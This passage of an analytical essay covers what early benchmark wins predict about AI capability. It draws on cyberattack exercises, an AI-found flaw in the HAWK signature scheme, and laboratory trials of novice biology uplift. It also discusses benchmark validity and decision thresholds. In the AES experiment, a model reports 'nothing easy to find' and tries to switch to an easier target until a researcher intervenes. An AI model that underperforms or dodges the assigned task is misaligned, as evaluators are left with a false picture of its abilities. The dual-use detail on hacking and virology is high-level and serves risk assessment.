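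The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, denies that recent models represent a sudden jump. It cites an early 2025 forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software problems, would reach 87% in early 2026, which was about right. This is fair evidence about programming in general, but it doesn't contradict Epoch's result, because a model can be ahead of the trend at breaking into software even if its ability to fix software is on trend.

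Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it had to rely on the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations. That number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools did. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs, so there may have been little left to find. It would be fairer to compare an old model and a new one on ordinary software, with the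 same budget for each.

Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. That advantage could still matter a lot to maintainers, who have to investigate about ten reports to find each flaw if only one in ten is real, but rarely waste time if nine in ten are.

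AISI has some direct evidence that these abilities work outside exercises. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of AISI's research platform, a defended cloud system. They found several real ones, including a previously unknown flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. People directed the search, so it doesn't show that a model could have broken in alone.

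Restricting a model gives defenders only limited time. AISI compared the best closed models with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

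On the whole, the cyber exercises gave about a year's warning. Models began to complete AISI's expert-level tasks around April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview was completing most of them and developing working attacks on real software. The exercises correctly indicated what kind of ability was coming and were off by several months on when it would arrive, a far better record than most in this history. They didn't predict how many flaws companies would find or how many attacks would follow, because these also depend on spending, who has access and how fast people fix their software.

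### The attack on HAWK

Mythos Preview had already found mistakes in how programmers wrote encryption software. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the model had also found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a *digital signature* scheme, which lets a computer check that a message comes from its claimed sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist future quantum computers, and nobody had yet deployed it.

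Experts had reviewed the cryptographic scheme HAWK for two years. Mythos Preview, working with an Anthropic researcher who wasn't a specialist in this branch of cryptography, improved on the best known attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The new attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remained impractical. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended, which would remove much of its appeal. The designers withdrew it, as Wetmore (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*.

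CryptanalysisBench, the benchmark for this ability, came too late to give any warning. Researchers published its 191 tasks on 20 July, but Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. Five models broke 65% to 86% of its easier schemes and six to 12 of its full-strength ones, according to The Hacker News (2026). Mathematics would have been a better early signal, because an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, and finding a hidden structure that breaks a signature scheme takes much the same reasoning.

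A second Anthropic experiment shows how easily a test can miss an ability if it stops after the first attempts. Researchers asked Mythos Preview to improve the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. In the first runs it gave up, reporting that there was "nothing easy to find". After a researcher told it to look for new ideas and rejected its attempts to switch to an easier target, the model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use.

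### A written test and a laboratory trial

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, asks about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment might have failed, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, of which 172 need images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

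Until then, such tests had been most useful for ruling out danger, because a model that knows much less than an expert about failed experiments probably can't guide a beginner through one. Once models beat the experts, the tests could no longer rule out danger, but high scores didn't show that a beginner could now do the work with a model's help. Whether a beginner can depends on *uplift*, which is how much more people achieve with an AI system than without it.

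In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked.

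The participants then worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks used a harmless virus and together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no instructions for the procedures and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

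With only nine successes in total, the trial gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect. The result is consistent with language models doing anything from cutting the success rate to a quarter of its level without them to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result if language models truly doubled the odds of success.

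Other measures mostly favoured the language models. Of the people given the models, 68.8% grew the cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

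Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Using the models more didn't predict success at growing cells. Much of the work involved judging how things looked, but 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image.

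Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials, tested the tasks separately and simplified some of them, so even the people who succeeded hadn't shown they could complete such a project alone. The trial also didn't measure uplift for trained biologists, who can ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

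Written tasks gave a very different result with models of about the same generation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) puts the number of beginners at 57 and lists o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 among the models. All three were also available in the laboratory trial, so most of the difference can't be due to weaker models.

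The usual explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain from laboratory work and find hard to put into words. If this were the only reason, better models would make little difference until they could do more than explain.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and found another cause (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). Before assembling DNA by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

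The success rate for the manual part was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. The higher figure may overstate how well participants in general would have done, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at handling the materials. But it shows that bad advice caused some of the failures that had looked like poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions.

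Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is little protection against misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. Growing cells was expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half the people without language models managed it. But very few in either group completed all three central tasks, so even basic skills were hard to combine within eight weeks.

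There is little laboratory evidence for newer models. Two earlier laboratory trials, with eight and ten people, were too small to draw many conclusions from. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. METR attributes the delay partly to the time such trials take. A team of four spent more than a year setting up the 2025 trial, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it was running. The $1.9 million cost was less of an obstacle, since some written benchmarks have cost as much. METR proposes running such trials about every six months.

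### What forecasters expected in the laboratory

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result before anyone knew it. The table gives the median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete the three central tasks.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
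| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had mostly underestimated AI in mathematics, but here they expected too much. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner, though the groups were too small to be sure of the ranking. They greatly overestimated how well people would do even without AI, so much of their error did not come from misjudging the models.

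After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of people with language models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues have since found that wrong advice was part of what held beginners back, so these forecasts may prove too low, as the early ones for MATH did.

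### Feedback and retries

The cyber exercises predicted real ability better than the virology test, partly because they were closer to the real task. A capture-the-flag server runs much the same kinds of software as a real server, and a model attacks both by typing commands. The virology test consisted of written questions, which involve no laboratory work.

Software also gives quick and fairly clear feedback. When an attack on a program fails, the attacker usually finds out within seconds and can try a variation. Companies can train models on tasks like this as they do on mathematics. The speed of checking mattered even within cryptography. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack from start to finish and see that it worked. Mythos Preview found the attack on weakened AES in a week, but that attack was far too slow to run, so two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was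 right.

Laboratory feedback is slower and harder to interpret than feedback from software. OpenAI points out that AI has advanced most visibly in fields where people can check ideas rigorously without physical experiments, while most advances in biology depend on such experiments. Cells may die days after a mistake, and their death could have any of several causes. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes routine lab work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built from the tidy charts in scientific papers may leave out.

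An unreliable model is much more dangerous when attempts are quick and easy to repeat. Mythos Preview first completed the simulated company network in three attempts out of ten. At that rate, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5), and an attacker can run all five at once. If a laboratory procedure had the same 30% chance but each attempt took two weeks, five attempts in sequence would take ten weeks, longer than the whole trial, and each would use up materials. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so the unreliability that delayed driverless cars for decades is much less of an obstacle to hacking.

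However, retries aren't always safe for an attacker in cyber security. An attacker can test an exploit thousands of times on a private copy of a program, but each failed attempt on a monitored network risks setting off an alarm. AISI therefore plans ranges with active defenders, which should give better evidence about attacks on well-protected organisations.

Automation could also make laboratory work more like software. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. A user needs less practical skill than in an ordinary laboratory. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and fixed some of its breakdowns. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells.

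## Criteria for reading a small benchmark win today

The table lists answers to the four questions for 13 early successes. A method counts as the same if later researchers enlarged it or added to it but kept the basic idea.

| Early success | Full-size task solved? | Same method? | Did the ability spread? | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM translation, 1954 | Yes | No | No | About 50 years too early |
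| Logic Theorist, 1956 | Yes | Partly | No | About 30 years too early |
| Perceptron, 1958 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Over 50 years too early |
| SHRDLU, 1970 | Mostly | No | No | About a generation too early |
| MYCIN and R1, about 1980 | Yes | No | No | About 25 years too early |
| Driving demonstrations, from 1987 | Partly | Partly | Partly | At least 3 years too early |
| Digit reading, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None given |
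| Chess programs, 1990 | Yes | Yes | No | 5 years too early |
| Watson, 2011 | Mostly | No | No | About 10 years too early |
| Text prediction, 2015–2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many experts expected too little |
| MATH, 2021 | Yes | Yes, with additions | Yes | 3 years too late |
| Cyber exercises, 2025 | Largely | Yes | Yes | Months too late |
| Virology test, 2025 | Not by beginners | – | Little | Expected success too high |

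Machines eventually solved nearly every full-size task, so people who predicted only that this would happen some day were almost always right. The cases differ much more in whether the original method solved the full-size task and whether the ability spread to other tasks. Forecasts based on the older successes were too early, while forecasters since 2021 have mostly underestimated progress, except in the biology laboratory.

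### Mitchell and Sutton on narrow wins

Mitchell argued in 2021 that people read too much into narrow successes because of four mistakes. One is the first-step fallacy, and another is assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. People find Go hard and charades easy, but a program that beats the Go champion may be hopeless at charades. Evolution had far longer to develop perception and movement than deliberate reasoning, and people hardly notice the work their brains do to see and move.

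People also trust names too much. In 1976 Drew McDermott complained that a researcher would label part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believe it understood something. He suggested calling it G0034 and checking whether the claim was still convincing. Mitchell makes the same complaint about benchmark names, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. The last mistake she describes is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body. This part of her argument has held up worst, since language models without bodies now prove theorems and write software. But she left open whether larger networks and more data would be enough for understanding.

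Rich Sutton drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that building researchers' knowledge of a subject into a program helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from a general method that uses far more computing power. He named two such methods, search and learning, and traced the pattern through chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. On this view, a narrow win on even a trivial task is informative if it comes from a general method that keeps improving with more computing power.

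People can easily miss a win of this kind. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech benchmark from the American defence research agency on which the most advanced AI couldn't beat "dumb" statistical methods. The result helped bring on an AI winter. By Sutton's reasoning, it was also a promising sign for the statistical methods, which went on to dominate the field.

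Mitchell looks mainly at the task and Sutton at the method. They would probably agree about the Georgetown program and MYCIN, which depended on hand-written knowledge of one subject. They disagree about GPT-3, where Sutton's approach predicted better, and about Deep Blue, where Mitchell's did. Sutton counts Deep Blue as a victory for search and treats the defeated chess researchers, who objected that brute force wasn't a general strategy, as bad losers. But they were right that Deep Blue's ability wouldn't carry over to other problems, because searching ahead requires exact rules, which few real problems have.

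Sutton's lesson also can't be used to predict when a method will succeed. Someone who followed it in 1958 would have taken the perceptron seriously and then waited half a century. And Sutton chose his examples knowing which methods had won.

### Eight questions about a small success

The history suggests eight things to ask about a new result:

1. How fast does the cost grow as the problem gets bigger?
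2. Is the method general, or did people build it for this domain?
3. Does the system do well on tasks nobody tuned it for?
4. Is there a series of results, or only one demonstration?
5. Does the real task share what made the small one manageable, above all cheap checking?
6. How reliable does the system have to be in real use?
7. Who chose the test items, and could they have leaked into the training data?
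8. Has anyone measured how scores relate to real outcomes?

Nobody can test these questions fairly on old cases, because anyone who applies them knows what happened next. Hindsight probably makes the questions look more reliable than they are, so the most useful cases are those where they still lead to the wrong prediction.

### Cost and method

Readers who ask how the resources needed grow with the size of the problem would rightly give less weight to the early successes of the Logic Theorist, the General Problem Solver and the Georgetown program. They would give more weight to the results on Hex and language models, where researchers measured that growth in advance.

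Chess is the main exception. The computing it required grew exponentially with search depth, but computers also sped up exponentially, and the world champion's strength was a nearly fixed target. If each extra ply takes six times as much computing and computers double in speed every two years, programs gain a ply about every five years. Without pruning, each ply would have taken 38 times as much computing, and programs would have gained one only every ten or eleven years. Exponential growth in required computing therefore rules out a goal only if the goal is many steps away. Judging by required computing was also too pessimistic for MATH, where better training made impossibly large models unnecessary.

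Generality is a better guide to whether an ability will spread. This criterion counts against the Georgetown codes, SHRDLU's procedures, MYCIN's rules and Watson's quiz-trained scoring, and in favour of the networks that read digits and predicted text. In 1958, generality was also almost the only reason to take the perceptron seriously. The perceptron had learned one trivial task in a demonstration by its own inventor, with no record of improvement. Anyone who simply tallied the eight answers would have dismissed it, and would have been right about the next few decades but misjudged the method.

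The General Problem Solver was meant to be general but stalled on larger problems, while R1, built entirely by hand for one task, did that task very well for years.

### Transfer and trends

Success on tasks nobody tuned a system for is strong evidence that its approach will lead to broader capabilities. GPT-2 beat purpose-built networks at predicting missing words in children's books, whereas SHRDLU could only discuss its simulated blocks. Failure to transfer is weaker evidence against an approach, because a small system may only lack size or data. LeCun's early networks did badly on complex pictures, and the network with the sentiment neuron was mediocre outside product reviews, yet both approaches later succeeded broadly.

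Testers can design benchmarks to test for transfer. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes puzzles from a game. Epoch doesn't name the game, so companies are unlikely to have trained for it. AI systems have improved at the puzzles anyway. On a benchmark that involves writing large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in programming languages with little training material as in common ones. Epoch is less sure how far this flexibility extends to work that is hard to check.

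A series of results is mainly useful for predicting when a capability will arrive. Chess ratings up to 1990 predicted the year of Kasparov's defeat almost exactly, while one perfect self-driving ride around Palo Alto misled Karpathy by many years. But the chess ratings didn't show whether skill at chess would lead to other capabilities. A series can also level off just before a jump, as ImageNet scores did in 2011, or suddenly speed up, as AISI's cyber results did in 2026.

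The order of competing methods is usually more stable than their scores. Many developers tested network designs with little compute on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that the models that did best on CIFAR-10 were largely the ones that did best on ImageNet. Researchers later made a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

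Hardt warns that rankings of language models are less stable, because people now combine scores from many tasks. Adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models. Even a stable ranking helps only with choosing a method, not with predicting what that method will be able to do.

### Checking and reliability

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a benchmark has to capture enough of the structure of the real setting to predict performance there. In this history, the most important part of that structure was whether results could be checked easily. A program can check whether a Go game was won, a formal proof is valid or a computer break-in succeeded, whether the problem is small or large, and AI advanced quickly at all three. Watson did well on quiz clues, which also have easily checked answers, but failed at cancer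 treatment, where answers are hard to check.

Judging tasks by whether their results can be checked automatically underestimates progress in language. No automatic check can reliably tell whether a conversation is good, but models learned to converse by predicting the next word of existing text, where the right answer is always known. More recently, scores on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly, although people have to judge every project. Automatic checking is good evidence that progress will be fast, but its absence is only weak evidence that progress will be slow.

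Reliability requirements explain why driverless cars took so long and why banks could use LeCun's digit reader early. People also use chatbots despite their frequent mistakes, because they can ignore a bad answer.

High reliability is the wrong standard for judging whether a model is useful to attackers, because they can often retry. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs roughly 3 ÷ p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would be useless as an employee, but an attacker who can afford to run it 300 times without being noticed will probably get in.

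This assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that always fails for the same reason gains nothing from trying again. Epoch AI reports that giving models more computing power to think with tends to bring logarithmic gains at best, so each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the one before. But it adds that an ability too expensive to use today may soon be affordable, because prices keep falling.

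### Test items and leaks

The Georgetown sentences and SHRDLU's rehearsed dialogue are doubtful evidence because of who chose the items, and item selection is still a problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 12.3% took their items only from data that was easy to get. One of its examples is AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

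Leaks are harder to rule out now that companies train models on much of the internet. Hardt compares the problem to an exam in which a worse student has crammed more. As a remedy, he describes giving every model the same practice material just before the test, so that they are equally prepared.

In some fields, testers can make sure that nobody trains on the answers. The organisers of the main contest in predicting protein shapes use proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. John Jumper shared a 2024 Nobel Prize for a program that predicts protein shapes, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls that prize the first for research driven by a benchmark.

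Good test items only ensure that the score is genuine. MYCIN did well on cases that an outsider had chosen, but its skill never extended to other kinds of problems. Virologists wrote the virology test, yet scores on it were a poor guide to beginners' laboratory work.

### Construct validity and real outcomes

Researchers usually check construct validity, meaning how well a test measures what it is meant to, in three ways:

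- Two tests of the same ability should give similar results (*convergent validity*).
- Tests of different abilities should agree less (*discriminant validity*).
- Scores should predict something outside the test (*predictive* or *criterion validity*).

Many benchmarks lack these checks. Of those Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, 16.0% came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

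Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with each other as closely as tests of the same ability did. Safety tests that supposedly measured the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Companies often report no other bias test when they release a model. McDermott's advice to ignore the names of programs seems equally good for benchmarks.

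In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations that all had scores on the same 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. The four benchmarks based on paid work didn't form a factor of their own, but Zhu could predict scores on them slightly better with three factors than with one, so a single number loses some information.

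How much a narrow win predicts depends on why scores in different subjects rise together. Epoch AI suggests that companies may be working on each subject separately, for example by buying training data for each, or that models may have something like a general ability. If companies are working subject by subject, a win in one is weak evidence about a subject they have ignored. If there is a general ability, a win in any subject is evidence about every other ability, including dangerous ones nobody has trained for. Nobody knows yet which explanation is closer to the truth.

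Predictive validity is the most useful kind of validity, but benchmarks can have less of it than hoped. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, gave 23 open-weight models four well-known tests of common sense and eight tasks that should require it, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. They checked whether the test scores improved predictions of performance on those tasks that already used a model's size and its scores on other subjects. The improvement was strongest and most consistent for two of the eight tasks, one about people's false beliefs and one about whether physical events are plausible. Versions of the tests with faulty questions removed or reworded predicted no better.

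A measured link is the best evidence where it exists. Measurements showed that results on small Hex boards and Poli's artificial exercises were predictive, and that a few extra points on ImageNet hardly mattered for detecting eye disease. But few of the older cases had a measured link, so a reader who insisted on one would have ignored the perceptron and the digit reader along with the dead ends. A link can also stop holding when developers train for the test, or when models move beyond the measured range.

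Epoch AI staff disagree in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* about how useful benchmarks still are. One suggests that scores explain less of what people want to know about a model than they used to. Another calls this almost a golden age, because benchmarks can reveal more when models are more capable.

### Combining the answers

The formula for updating the odds after one toy success can also be applied to several answers in turn. Each answer multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, the first chance in the table below divided by the second. All the figures are invented. The example starts with a method that has a 20% chance of leading to wide ability, or odds of one to four.

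| Evidence | Chance if the method will lead on | Chance if it won't | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It passes a small benchmark | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| It does well on tasks nobody tuned it for | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 57% |
| The real task has no cheap check | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 40% |

Most methods that turned out to be dead ends also won on small benchmarks, so a benchmark win changes the forecast less than any other criterion. Transfer to other tasks changes it most, because few of those methods achieved it.

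Multiplying like this is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose the method passes three benchmarks that all measure much the same thing. Counting them separately would raise the probability from 20% to 46%, but it should rise only to about 27%. Given what Desai and Zhu found, ten wins by one model probably provide much less evidence than ten independent results would.

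Low scores should be judged the same way. Designers often publish a benchmark because current models fail it, so promising and hopeless methods all start near zero, and the likelihood ratio of a low first score is close to one. This helps explain why the first results on MATH, the Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3 predicted the following year's results so poorly.

Nobody has real values for these ratios, because so few of the dead ends left a record.

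### Three results from 2026

The eight questions have quite different answers for three recent successes. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks. In February, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that beginners with language models did better on computer-based biology tasks than experts and than beginners with only the internet. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

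| Question | Simulated network attacks | Computer-based biology | ARC-AGI-3 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in cost | More computing completes more steps | Unknown for laboratory work | Unknown for larger problems |
| General method? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer? | Yes, to real software | Little, in a laboratory | Unclear |
| Series of results? | Yes | Few comparable studies | Yes, but only since March |
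| Cheap checking in real use? | Mostly | No | Depends on the job |
| Reliability needed | Low for an attacker | High, since attempts are slow | Depends on the job |
| Who chose the items? | A government institute | Researchers | The foundation that runs the test |
| Measured link to outcomes? | Partial | Yes, and it is weak | None |

The cyber result is a serious warning. AISI notes that its estimates of the doubling time are close to METR's figure of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024, so the rapid progress isn't limited to its own exercises. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the latest models have saturated AISI's tests and forecasts have become unreliable. Based on this evidence, we can expect successful attacks on weakly defended networks now, but we can't predict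 when attacks on well-defended ones will succeed.

In biology, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is a better guide than the computer-based tasks. The gap between its two groups had a P value of 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four. Success on the computer-based tasks was therefore weak evidence about what beginners could do in a laboratory with the models of mid-2025.

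This doesn't show that the models of 2026 are harmless in biology. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that beginners are probably the wrong people to test, because help for experts matters more and will come first. This is plausible, since experts already have the manual skills that beginners lack, but it needs its own trial.

The ARC-AGI-3 result depends heavily on the *harness*. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this as the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between requests. OpenAI's version kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The games come without instructions, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

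OpenAI declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived, partly because of the higher score. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the success impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and expected the model to do best where answers can be verified. The eight questions support his reading, mainly because nobody has measured what a given score implies about performance in any job. Programs built for a contest can also do very well on such puzzles, so a high score is only modest evidence of general ability. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry on the older ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

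### False alarms and missed warnings

A 40% chance that a method will lead to wide ability may be enough for one decision and too little for another. Let F be the cost of acting when there turns out to be no danger, and M the cost of failing to act when there is. On average, acting is cheaper if the probability of danger is above

F ÷ (F + M).

In another invented example, delaying a safe model does one unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 49, so delay is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 2%. An investor who would lose four units by backing a dead end, and only one by missing a success, should wait until the probability of success reaches 80%. At 40%, it makes sense to delay the model but not to invest. Much of the argument between people who call a result alarming and people who call it hype may be about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

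A low threshold leads to many false alarms. Near 2%, about 49 in 50 will be false, and officials who have responded to a dozen of them may ignore the next one. The first steps should therefore be easy ones, such as repeating a test with new items or different settings. Even a small chance of danger justifies that much effort, while holding back a model that many people would find useful needs stronger evidence.

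The settings are especially worth checking because a poor setup can hide an ability. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. It scored 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products. Such an underestimate is more serious on a test of hacking or virology than on a puzzle, because it could lead a government to approve a model much more capable than the testers believe.

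Models might also improve after the test. Epoch AI points out that tests before release can't set an upper limit on what a model will do if it can get better at a task by repeating it. Epoch checks for this by having models play a long strategy board game repeatedly, and so far the models have improved little, if at all.
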